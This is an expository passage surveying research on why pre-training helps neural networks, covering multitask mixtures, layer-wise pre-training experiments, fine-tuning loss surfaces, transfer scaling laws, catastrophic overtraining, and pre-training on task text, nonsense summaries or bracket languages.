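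The theorem assumes that the task is natural, so they checked this with a small GPT-2 model. Using only the probabilities of about 30 relevant words, a linear classifier labelled 82.6 percent of film-review sentences correctly, and 85.4 percent with a prompt added. Using the model's internal vector for the sentence gave 87.5 percent without a prompt, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4 percent. The theory does not fully explain why the internal vector does better, and it does not cover fine-tuning or tasks other than classification. But it suggests an advantage of word prediction over translation as preparation for many tasks, because the next word can be the answer to a question about sentiment, topic or fact, while a review translated into German still has to be classified.

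### A hundred labelled tasks at once

T5's mixture had only a few dozen labelled datasets. *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) collected 107 labelled tasks with 18 million examples and mixed them with the same web text. The ExT5 model has the same design as T5 and trained on the same number of tokens, about a trillion. At the 220-million-parameter size, it scored 79.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with 76.1 for T5.

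A mixture of 48 tasks, selected because they had helped one another in fine-tuning, scored 76.4, below the average of 77.0 for random sets of 55 tasks. The full mixture did better than both, and better than a separate stage of labelled training after ordinary pre-training, which scored 78.1.

Some of the gain on SuperGLUE may come from having SuperGLUE's own training examples in the mixture. But ExT5 also improved on a set of science questions outside the mixture, from 26.5 to 36.4 percent. On English-to-German translation, also outside the mixture, it gained only 0.02 BLEU.

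The benefit shrank as the models grew, from 3.8 points on SuperGLUE at the smallest size to 2.0, 0.7 and finally 0.4 at the largest. Larger models had less room to improve, but the labelled tasks also removed a smaller share of their remaining error, falling from 16 to 4 percent. Part of the reason may be that the larger models trained on four passages of web text for each labelled example, while the smallest trained on two. Training without web text gave much worse results, and Aribandi and colleagues conclude that training on a large unlabelled corpus "is still crucial".

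### Questions and instructions in late pre-training

Labelled data has since returned to pre-training, mostly near the end. Developers often finish with a shorter stage on selected text, called mid-training or annealing, that includes questions with answers and instructions with responses. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that even about 1 percent of instruction data greatly reduces the instruction training a model needs afterwards. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a 100-billion-token mid-training mixture draws 5 percent of its tokens from Flan, a collection of labelled tasks rewritten as instructions. The share is larger in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), where data in the style of fine-tuning examples makes up 27.8 percent of a 1.26-trillion-token pool.

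*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test of the effect. Two models started from the same partly trained checkpoint and trained for another 50,000 steps, one on natural text alone and the other on a mixture containing 7 percent instruction data. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, by about 7 points, enough to change the order of public rankings. Seven of the eight reported scores rose, and one fell by 5.4 points.

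For mathematics, such data can matter more than web text. In a *MixtureVitae* (2025) experiment, a model trained on 100 billion tokens of mixed data solved 47 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. The score was 41 percent without the web text and 3 percent without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that a GSM8K score rose from 35.3 to 83.3 percent after training on 100 billion tokens of instructions and responses, although the test format also changed.

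Part of these gains probably comes from practice with the test format. The annealing data in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes paraphrased training examples from 25 standard benchmarks. After such training, a higher score on a similar benchmark is weaker evidence of general ability.

The shortage of annotators limits this practice less than it limited CoVe or InferSent, because much of the new data does not need annotators. *Olmo 3* classifies its instruction data and reasoning examples as synthetic. Several of the reasoning sets consist of answers written by other language models, which were first trained on raw text.

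## Why fine-tuning a pre-trained model is faster and ends better

Pre-training might reduce the number of training steps a network needs to reach a given error, and it might also lower the error the network finally reaches. These claims are separate because if a network with random starting weights catches up when it trains for longer, pre-training has saved time on the task without improving the result. ELMo's role-labelling system needed ten passes through the data where the old one needed 486, which is evidence of speed. GPT-1 scored an average of 14.8 points higher than the same network without pre-training, which is evidence of a better result if the network without pre-training had trained for long enough.

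### Two explanations, tested on handwritten digits

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tested two competing explanations in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). Under the optimisation hypothesis, pre-training puts the weights where gradient descent can reach a lower training loss. Under the regularisation hypothesis, it confines them to a region where the model does better on new examples, even if the training loss there is no lower.

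They studied layer-wise pre-training, which had made networks with several hidden layers practical from 2006 onwards. One version works like this:

1. Set a random part of each input image to zero, and train the first layer to reconstruct the original image.
2. Freeze that layer and train the next one in the same way on its output. Repeat for each further layer.
3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on labelled images.

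Erhan and colleagues worked mainly with MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They pre-trained on these same images without the labels, so the network got no additional data, but pre-training still helped. Without pre-training, the test error rose when the network had more than two hidden layers, and networks with five did not train successfully. With pre-training, the error fell steadily up to four layers. They repeated the runs with up to 400 sets of random starting weights, and the pre-trained networks also varied less from run to run.

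In one experiment, pre-training helped mainly because of how the weights fitted together, rather than their size. Researchers drew random weights from the same distribution as the pre-trained ones, layer by layer, which kept their typical sizes but removed the relationships between them. With two hidden layers, networks that started from these weights had a test error of 1.69 percent, compared with 1.77 percent for ordinary random weights and 1.37 percent for real pre-training.

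Several results then favoured regularisation. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, the pre-trained ones had a lower loss on the test images. Pre-training also made very small networks worse, as expected if it further restricts networks that already have little capacity. When the group trained networks to the end, the pre-trained ones had a higher training error and a lower test error. A 2007 experiment had seemed to support the optimisation hypothesis because pre-trained networks reached a lower training error, but the researchers had stopped training early.

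The benefit of an ordinary regulariser shrinks as the training set grows, because there are fewer chance patterns to fit. Erhan and colleagues tested whether pre-training behaves this way, using a program that distorts MNIST digits to generate a practically endless supply of new ones. After 10 million examples, the pre-trained networks still performed better. They also made fewer errors on the examples they had trained on, as the optimisation hypothesis predicts.

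Erhan's group settled on an explanation that combines the two. The early steps of gradient descent largely determine which valley of the loss the network ends up in, and pre-training selects that valley. With little data, many valleys have a low training loss, and the pre-trained network's valley also has a low loss on new examples. With nearly unlimited data, the training error and the error on new examples become almost the same, so a better valley lowers both. The group supported this explanation by replacing one million of the 10 million examples at a time. Replacing the earliest examples changed the finished network more than replacing those in the middle, and pre-training reduced this sensitivity.

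The experiments used small images, and the experiments with unlimited data used a single set of starting weights. Erhan and colleagues accept that other data might lead to different conclusions. Training error is also an imperfect test of the optimisation hypothesis. As the review *Representation Learning* (2012) points out, the top two layers of a deep network can fit the training set whether or not the layers below compute anything useful.

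### Why layer-wise pre-training disappeared

Within a few years, researchers could train deep networks from random weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) lists the techniques that made this possible: carefully scaled starting weights, better versions of gradient descent, and convolutional networks, which are designed for images. It also reviews evidence that pre-training still helped alongside these techniques, but record results no longer required it.

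*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), a thesis on related methods, adds that large labelled datasets and easier-to-use regularisers had become available. Layer-wise pre-training had no good rule for when to stop. It was also greedy, meaning it trained each layer without regard to what later layers or the final task would need. A layer could discard a detail that mattered for the labels, and the layers above could not recover it.

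Most of these reasons did not apply to language models. ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT train all their layers together on a single prediction loss, so they are not greedy in this sense. Most language tasks also still lacked the large labelled datasets that had made pre-training unnecessary for images.

### Object detectors that caught up from scratch

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár tested whether computer vision's usual pre-training on ImageNet improved the final result or only sped up training. They trained networks to find and outline objects in COCO, a set of 118,000 photographs, and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. After 180,000 training steps, a network with random starting weights scored 36.8 and a pre-trained one 40.3. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1.

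Most earlier comparisons had used training schedules that suited fine-tuning but were too short for a network trained from scratch, which had to learn edges and textures as well as objects. The time saved by fine-tuning also doesn't account for the time spent on pre-training. Kaiming He and colleagues count 100 passes through 1.28 million ImageNet images followed by about 24 passes through COCO, against about 72 passes through COCO from scratch. COCO images are much larger, so both approaches process roughly 9 trillion pixels. Pre-training saves computation overall only if several tasks share the same pre-trained network.

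Networks with and without pre-training still performed equally well when He and colleagues cut the training set to less than a tenth of its size. With even less data, the network without pre-training performed worse.

| COCO training images | Average precision from scratch | Average precision with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
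| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch eventually matched the pre-trained one's training loss, so it had overfitted rather than failed to optimise. He and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the pre-trained network, but retuning them for the network trained from scratch raised its score only to 5.4.

On this evidence, pre-training makes learning faster at every size of dataset, but improves the final result only when labelled data is scarce. How much labelled data is enough depends on the task. On PASCAL VOC, which has 15,000 training images but fewer labelled objects in each, the network trained from scratch scored 77.6, compared with 82.7 for the pre-trained one, even with eight times as many steps. ImageNet's labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is, which limits how much they can help with locating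 objects. Predicting words may prepare a network better for language tasks than classifying pictures prepares it for detection.

### The loss surface around BERT

*Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2019) compared fine-tuning the larger BERT with training the same network from scratch on four GLUE tasks. Fine-tuning took three to five passes through the labelled data. Training from scratch took eight passes on the sentiment task SST-2 and sixteen on the others, and its training loss still tended to stay higher.

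To see why, they plotted the loss around the starting weights. Nobody can draw a surface with 340 million dimensions, so they took a two-dimensional slice:

f(α, β) = loss(θ₀ + αδ₁ + βδ₂)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, and δ₁ is their total change from training on the task. The second direction, δ₂, is the change from training on a different dataset, rescaled to the same length. The point (0, 0) is therefore the start of training and (1, 0) is the end. Hao and colleagues computed the loss on a 40 by 40 grid, with α and β running from −4 to 4.

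When training started from a pre-trained model, the loss fell smoothly and training ended in a wide, flat valley of the loss surface. Training from random weights followed a rougher path to a narrower valley. The width matters because the loss surface for new examples is shifted slightly from the one for training examples, and in a narrow valley a small shift can put the finished network on a steep slope. This may be why BERT resisted overfitting on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. Its accuracy stayed about the same when Hao and colleagues fine-tuned it for twenty more passes than the usual five.

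The plots are suggestive, but they show only two directions out of 340 million, and flat valleys are only known to correlate with good generalisation. Fine-tuning from pre-trained weights can also fail. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) has similar plots for runs that failed on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. Those runs started from the same pre-trained weights as the successful ones but ended in a valley with a high training loss.

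Hao and colleagues also restored parts of the fine-tuned network to their pre-trained values. Restoring the lowest eight of BERT's 24 layers changed its accuracy on the inference task MNLI from 86.5 to 86.7 percent, and on MRPC from 90.2 to 88.0. Restoring the top eight reduced MNLI accuracy to 32.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would give. Much of what the lower layers had learned from raw text already suited the new tasks.

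### How few numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust

By the usual reasoning, a model as large as BERT should have overfitted badly on MRPC. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, investigated whether fine-tuning really needs that much freedom. They changed the weights only through a small set of adjustable numbers z:

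θ = θ₀ + P(z)

The pre-trained weights θ₀ stay fixed, and P is a fixed random linear map that converts the d numbers in z into a change for every weight. With d = 2, one weight might change by 0.3z₁ − 1.2z₂ and another by 0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂. Training adjusts only z₁ and z₂, so it cannot change any weight independently. A refined version also learns a scaling factor for each layer, and these factors count towards d.

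They report d₉₀, the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. If adjusting all the weights gives 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent. They tried values of d from 10 to 10,000 on two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and the much larger QQP.

| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC (3,700 examples) | d₉₀ on QQP (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT, larger | 1,037 | 1,200 |
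| RoBERTa, smaller | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 207 | 774 |

The larger RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters, but tuning 207 numbers was enough to adapt it to MRPC. The true minimum may be lower, because a random map is unlikely to pick the most useful directions. But the target, 90 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy, is easier to reach than it sounds. About 67 percent of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" is already about 67 percent accurate. If full fine-tuning reaches 90 percent accuracy, the target is 81 percent, and tuning the 207 numbers has to add only about 14 of the 23 points between that baseline and the full result.

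Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained the smaller RoBERTa again and measured d₉₀ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d₉₀ fell throughout the 200,000 steps, although pre-training involved none of those tasks. Harder tasks had a higher d₉₀ at every stage. Across published models, including BERT and T5, larger models tended to have a lower d₉₀ on MRPC. Those models also differ in training method and data, so this comparison is less controlled.

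A standard result in learning theory explains why a small d should limit overfitting. For a model trained through d adjustable numbers on m examples, with high probability,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

For the larger RoBERTa on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is 0.24. Using all 355 million weights instead of the 207 numbers would give about 310, making the bound useless. Neither figure is an error rate, because the O notation omits a constant, but the difference shows why the number of parameters can be a poor guide to overfitting. The bound covers only models trained by adjusting the small set of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did not prove that it behaves as if it were adjusting only a few.

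### What pre-training is worth in data

ULMFiT matched training from scratch while using a tenth of the labels or fewer, but that result covers one network and two datasets. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for a formula to predict how much data pre-training saves. They pre-trained Transformers of many sizes on 24 billion characters of English text, then fine-tuned them on different amounts of Python code and compared them with networks trained on Python alone.

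Their measure is the effective data transferred, D_T. It is the additional Python that a network of the same size would need, when trained from scratch, to match the loss of the pre-trained one. If a pre-trained model fine-tuned on 1 million characters does as well as a model trained from scratch on 50 million, D_T is 49 million. When fine-tuning data is scarce, D_T follows a power law:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

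D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those in the word vectors. For transfer from English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

- 300,000 to the power 0.18 is about 9.7.
- 40 million to the power 0.38 is about 774.
- D_T is therefore 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters.

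The formula estimates that pre-training was equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as was used for fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues measured a factor of about 1,000 in this case, so the formula, which they fitted to many sizes at once, is off by about a factor of two here. The table shows the formula's predictions for a model or dataset ten times larger.

| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred | Multiple of the fine-tuning data |
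|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |

The multiple falls quickly as the fine-tuning data grows, in line with the results on Yelp and Amazon reviews, and rises with model size. With a fixed amount of Python code, networks trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size, while pre-trained ones kept improving. Devlin's group had seen the same pattern when they enlarged BERT for MRPC.

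The content of the pre-training data also matters. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the text with code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. For the first example in the table, that gives a multiple of about 1,800. They also checked whether stray Python in the English text could explain the results. If it did, adding 0.3 percent Python, about as much as would have accounted for the larger models' performance before fine-tuning, should have doubled those models' effective data. The effective data instead increased 4.5 times, so most of the original benefit must have come from the English.

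The Python in these experiments is unannotated, and the task in both pre-training and fine-tuning is to predict the next token. The formula therefore measures how much pre-training makes up for a shortage of a particular kind of text. Hernandez and colleagues say they do not know how far it applies to labelled examples. They tested no other pair of datasets.

In these experiments, fine-tuning on the smallest Python dataset needed between a fifth and a half as many passes over the data as training from scratch, but on large ones it needed about the same number.

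### When pre-training gets in the way

Pre-training made the smallest models worse when Python data was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pre-trained first. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python a model of each size needed to come within 1 percent of its best possible loss, and small pre-trained models still lagged behind those trained from scratch with 10 or even 100 times that amount.

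Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the weights seem to have settled into values that suit English and can no longer adapt fully to code. Erhan and colleagues similarly found that supervised training does not move a model out of the valley where pre-training put it. That valley was a good one in their experiments, but a tiny model that has filled its capacity with English may be in a poor one for Python. Hernandez and colleagues did not tune the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might have helped, and they caution that large models could behave differently.

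*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a formula that also includes the amount of pre-training, p. With f for the amount of fine-tuning data, it is

loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the transfer gap G remains. G represents what no amount of the original pre-training text can teach about the new data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Under this formula, more pre-training can stop helping but never raises the loss. The formula was fitted to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and according to the study, other formulas might predict better.

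### Models that trained on too much text

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found cases where longer pre-training made a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text were steadily better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. The 3-trillion-token copy did roughly as well as one trained on half as much text. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

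"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports that longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, and attributes this to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. In experiments on small models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pre-trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Up to a point, the improvement from further pre-training outweighs the extra damage, but beyond that point the damage is greater.

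They derive the same pattern for a simple network with two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one by one, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, γ the size of the noise and d the width of the network. Learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

Once the features are weak enough that σₙ is below 2dγ², this is positive, and learning more makes the disturbed network worse. A feature learned late contributes little, but it adds another direction in which noise can degrade the network.

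A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, choosing the best learning rate for each new task prevented the decline on some tasks. On others, such as the inference task RTE, the model eventually got worse at both the new task and predicting ordinary web text.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, perhaps because they had seen far less text for their size, about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 for OLMo-1B when its decline began. Springer and colleagues leave open whether larger models would decline with more text. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers some independent support. In BERT models tested after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps, longer pre-training did not consistently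 make fine-tuning less sensitive to small disturbances.

### Is the amount of text to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) propose a different cause in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which improves the finished base model. They argue that the lower rate also lets the weights settle in a sharper valley of the loss, where fine-tuning steps do more damage.

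Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training and then fell. Its sensitivity to noise was flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell, and the amount it forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, both should have risen gradually. In the OLMo-1B run, the learning rate fell as the number of tokens grew, so we can't tell from those results which was responsible.

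Springer and colleagues had anticipated this problem in their experiments with small models. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, whether it used 4 billion tokens or 128 billion, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The amount of text also seems to matter, then, at least in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as partly correlational and claim only that the token count is not the sole cause.

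Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested pre-training without learning rate decay on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models that kept a constant learning rate after a short initial rise were sometimes worse at the end of pre-training than models whose learning rate decayed, but they were consistently better after fine-tuning. This was also true of overtrained models. A developer who picks the base model with the lowest loss may therefore pick one that is harder to adapt.

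These sharp valleys are consistent with the wide ones that Hao and colleagues found around BERT. Hao's group compared pre-trained weights with random ones on the loss of a new task, while Rofin's group compared later stages of pre-training with earlier ones. Pre-trained weights can be a much better starting point than random weights and still become more fragile towards the end of pre-training.

Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. When they stopped several models at the same fine-tuning loss, the ones trained at lower rates had kept more of their earlier abilities. Another option is to change the task less abruptly. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), long pre-training harmed OLMo-1B less when fine-tuning began with the pre-training loss and shifted gradually to the new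 one. Mixing a constant share of pre-training text into the fine-tuning data also helped, much as keeping a language-modelling loss during fine-tuning had helped Ramachandran's translation models in 2016.

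## Tests of whether the gain needs a large outside corpus

Pre-training could give a network knowledge that a few thousand labelled examples can't teach, such as what an enzyme does or what usually happens to a glass dropped on tiles. It could also give the network starting weights that make a new task easier to learn, whatever the pre-training text was about. If outside knowledge accounts for the gain, the gain should disappear when researchers remove the outside text. Some have tested this by pre-training on only the task's own text, others by pre-training on data that isn't language.

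### Only the task's own text

Dai and Le pre-trained on film reviews alone in 2015, but they did not compare the result with pre-training on a large general corpus. Krishna, Garg and colleagues made that comparison in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022), using ten classification datasets ranging from 27 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes of text. They pre-trained a network on the training examples without their labels, then fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels. They compared this with the same kind of network pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, about 10 to 500 times as much text. Most of the tests used a 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA, which learns to detect where a second network has filled in hidden words wrongly.

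The table shows accuracy on six of the datasets. The Wikipedia sample has the same size as the task's own text.

| Dataset | Size (MB) | From scratch | Task's own text | Wikipedia sample | Books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 27 | 91.75 | 94.34 | 93.51 | 93.72 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 43 | 82.93 | 90.66 | 89.16 | 90.34 |
| MNLI (inference) | 65 | 65.49 | 78.39 | 78.64 | 82.29 |
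| PAWS (paraphrase) | 139 | 50.00 | 97.53 | 97.42 | 97.30 |
| Discovery (choose the linking word) | 293 | 17.00 | 22.38 | 22.47 | 24.55 |
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 461 | 61.94 | 65.26 | 64.37 | 64.55 |

Pre-training on the task's own text gave better results than pre-training on the large corpus on seven of the ten datasets. On average, it produced 104 percent of the large corpus's improvement over training from scratch. It fell clearly short on MNLI and Discovery, with 77 and 71 percent. Pre-training on the larger Yahoo dataset worked better for those two, so the shortfall may have come from too little text or too little variety in it.

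Pre-training on the Wikipedia sample worked almost as well as pre-training on the task's own text, and slightly better on MNLI and Discovery, so the benefit did not depend on seeing the task's examples in advance. On the GLUE benchmark, a model pre-trained only on Yahoo Answers scored 79.5, compared with 79.4 for the model pre-trained on the large corpus and 53.2 for the network without pre-training. The kind of text still mattered, because a model pre-trained on Amazon reviews scored only 66.1, despite having three times as much text as the Yahoo Answers model.

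Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, which has 110 million parameters, and pre-training on the task's own text gave better results than the large corpus on five of the ten datasets. Percentages of the improvement can mislead here because RoBERTa did so poorly without pre-training. It scored 31.8 percent on MNLI, slightly worse than guessing among three labels, so most of its improvement came from being able to train at all. The task's own text produced 88 percent of the large corpus's benefit on MNLI, but the figure would be about 62 percent if RoBERTa had scored 65.5 percent without pre-training, as ELECTRA did.

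The shortfall was larger on tasks other than classification. RoBERTa scored 67 on SQuAD after pre-training on the task's own text and 82 after pre-training on books and Wikipedia. On named-entity recognition the scores were 73 and 86. On SWAG, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a described scene, they were 45 and 70.

Models with similar accuracy may also have learned different things. On MNLI, exactly one of the two kinds of pre-trained ELECTRA was right on 14.8 percent of the test examples. For two fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained model, the figure was only about 7 percent.

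These results do not rule out knowledge as a cause. At five or six characters per word, the ten datasets contain roughly 5 million to 250 million words each, enough for a model to learn a good deal about language and the subject of the task.

### A small part of the corpus, chosen by search

Many annotated datasets are much smaller than that. Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining*, therefore let a network train on a little outside text, selected for each task. Their method, TLM, works in three steps:

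1. A search program takes each labelled example as a query and retrieves the documents in a general corpus that best match its words, up to 5,000 per example. A sentence about a compound that suppresses the enzyme cyclooxygenase-2, for instance, retrieves a passage that describes the enzyme's role in inflammation.
2. A network with random weights learns to predict hidden words in the retrieved documents and the task's text. It learns to predict the task's labels at the same time.
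3. The network continues training on the labels alone.

Yao and colleagues tested TLM on eight classification tasks from news, reviews, computer science and biomedicine. The table gives average F1 scores. Its computation figures cover one task for TLM and pre-training for BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model | Outside text used | Computation (10^18 operations) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 16 GB | 28 | 83.46 |
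| TLM, small | 0.91 GB | 2.7 | 83.78 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 160 GB | 4,360 | 85.50 |
| TLM, large | 3.64 GB | 76 | 85.74 |

On IMDb, TLM scored 1.5 points below the corresponding RoBERTa model at medium size and 0.4 points below at large size. On GLUE, the small TLM averaged 82.6 and BERT averaged 83.0, with one of the larger gaps on MNLI.

Removing the outside text altogether affected results very differently on large and small datasets. SciERC and ChemProt, where the task is to identify how scientific terms or molecules relate to one another, have fewer than 5,000 examples each.

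| Documents retrieved per example | AG News | SciERC | ChemProt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 51.2 | 55.1 |
| 50 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 94.3 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| 5,000 | 94.4 | 86.1 | 83.6 |

Pre-training on an outside corpus made little difference on AG News, which has 120,000 labelled articles, but helped a lot on the two small datasets. None of the ten classification datasets in the 2022 study was that small. Pre-training on the task's text alone is therefore an option mainly for tasks that already have plenty of text.

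Documents helped even when they were not chosen for relevance. With randomly chosen documents, the scores were 83.8 on SciERC and 80.7 on ChemProt, which gave at least 90 percent of the improvement from searching. Choosing relevant documents added another two or three points.

TLM still needs a large corpus to search. Making that corpus ten times larger raised scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the three datasets tested. The network also has to be trained again for every task. The large version needs about one fifty-seventh of RoBERTa's computation per task, so pre-training RoBERTa once takes less computation after about 57 tasks, ignoring the small amount needed for fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that TLM gives up generality for efficiency.

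### Summaries of nonsense

Even random Wikipedia articles contain grammar, word meanings and facts. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton excluded all of these in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021) by pre-training a small T5 on nonsense. They made a vocabulary of 5,000 three-letter strings, such as "aaa" and "baa", and built documents from sentences of 5 to 15 randomly chosen strings. They then used a program to generate a "summary" of each document through simple operations, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contains a keyword.

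After training the network on 100,000 such documents, they fine-tuned it on real summaries. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

| Summaries | Random weights | Nonsense | Same operations on Wikipedia text | Standard T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN and Daily Mail) | 9.9 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Basketball games (Rotowire) | 4.0 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
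| News (XSum) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 10.2 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 24.7 |

On the first two datasets, pre-training on nonsense gave an average of 95 percent of the standard model's gain. On the other two, which have much shorter summaries, it gave 37 percent.

Pre-training on nonsense gave the network a better starting point without teaching it any language, and much of what it learned was how to copy. One pre-training task was to put shuffled sentences back in order, which raised the CNN and Daily Mail score to 28.6. When the network only had to output the sentences' positions, without copying them, the score was 7.2, lower than with no pre-training. An LSTM with a built-in copying mechanism reached 29.7 from random weights and gained almost nothing from pre-training on nonsense. Copying helps a lot with news summaries because the first three sentences of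 an article already make a good one. But the network still has to learn to copy, which is difficult from the 10,000 examples used for each news dataset.

### Music, code and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, tested which kinds of structure transfer to language. They trained LSTMs to predict the next item in various sequences, froze the recurrent layers, and then trained only new word vectors on Spanish. In two of the artificial corpora, numbers always occur in pairs, which are nested in one ("3 7 7 3") and free to cross in the other ("3 7 3 7").

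| Training data for the recurrent layers | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Pairs that can cross | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Japanese | 108 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Compared with training on random words, training on pairs of numbers reduced loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by almost half as much as training on Spanish did. English gave 78 percent of the Spanish improvement, although the experiment treated English and Spanish words as entirely separate. Nesting the pairs, which resembles the structure of clauses within clauses, made no difference. The useful skill may have been keeping track of an earlier item until its partner appears. But every human language tested worked better than code or number pairs, so the artificial data lacked something that real language provides.

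A network with frozen recurrent layers can't replace what it learned from music or brackets. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical approach by training a Transformer briefly on brackets and then in full on web text. Their best artificial language requires every bracket to close but lets different kinds cross, as in "([{])}". A 1-billion-parameter model trained first on 30 million tokens of brackets matched the loss of a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33 percent fewer.

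Training on random strings made the later model worse, and so did too much training on brackets. Strings that had the same frequencies of short bracket sequences, but didn't follow the rule that brackets must match, were less useful than correctly matched strings. Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the model's attention units that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model predicted text better with only these units switched on than with only a random half switched on, so it had kept using them.

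### Does the saving hold up?

The 33 percent figure came from a single run in English. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (August 2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tested the method on six European languages, with several model sizes, two tokenizers and four bracket languages. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

For the smallest models, brackets helped in all three runs for 20 of 48 combinations and hurt in all three for 6. In the other 22, the result depended on the seed. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of 8 combinations, compared with 13 of 40 for Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish together. Only one bracket language helped all six languages every time, and only with the Llama tokenizer. Riazhskykh and colleagues examined more than 20 properties of the languages, such as sentence length, but found almost no explanation for these differences.

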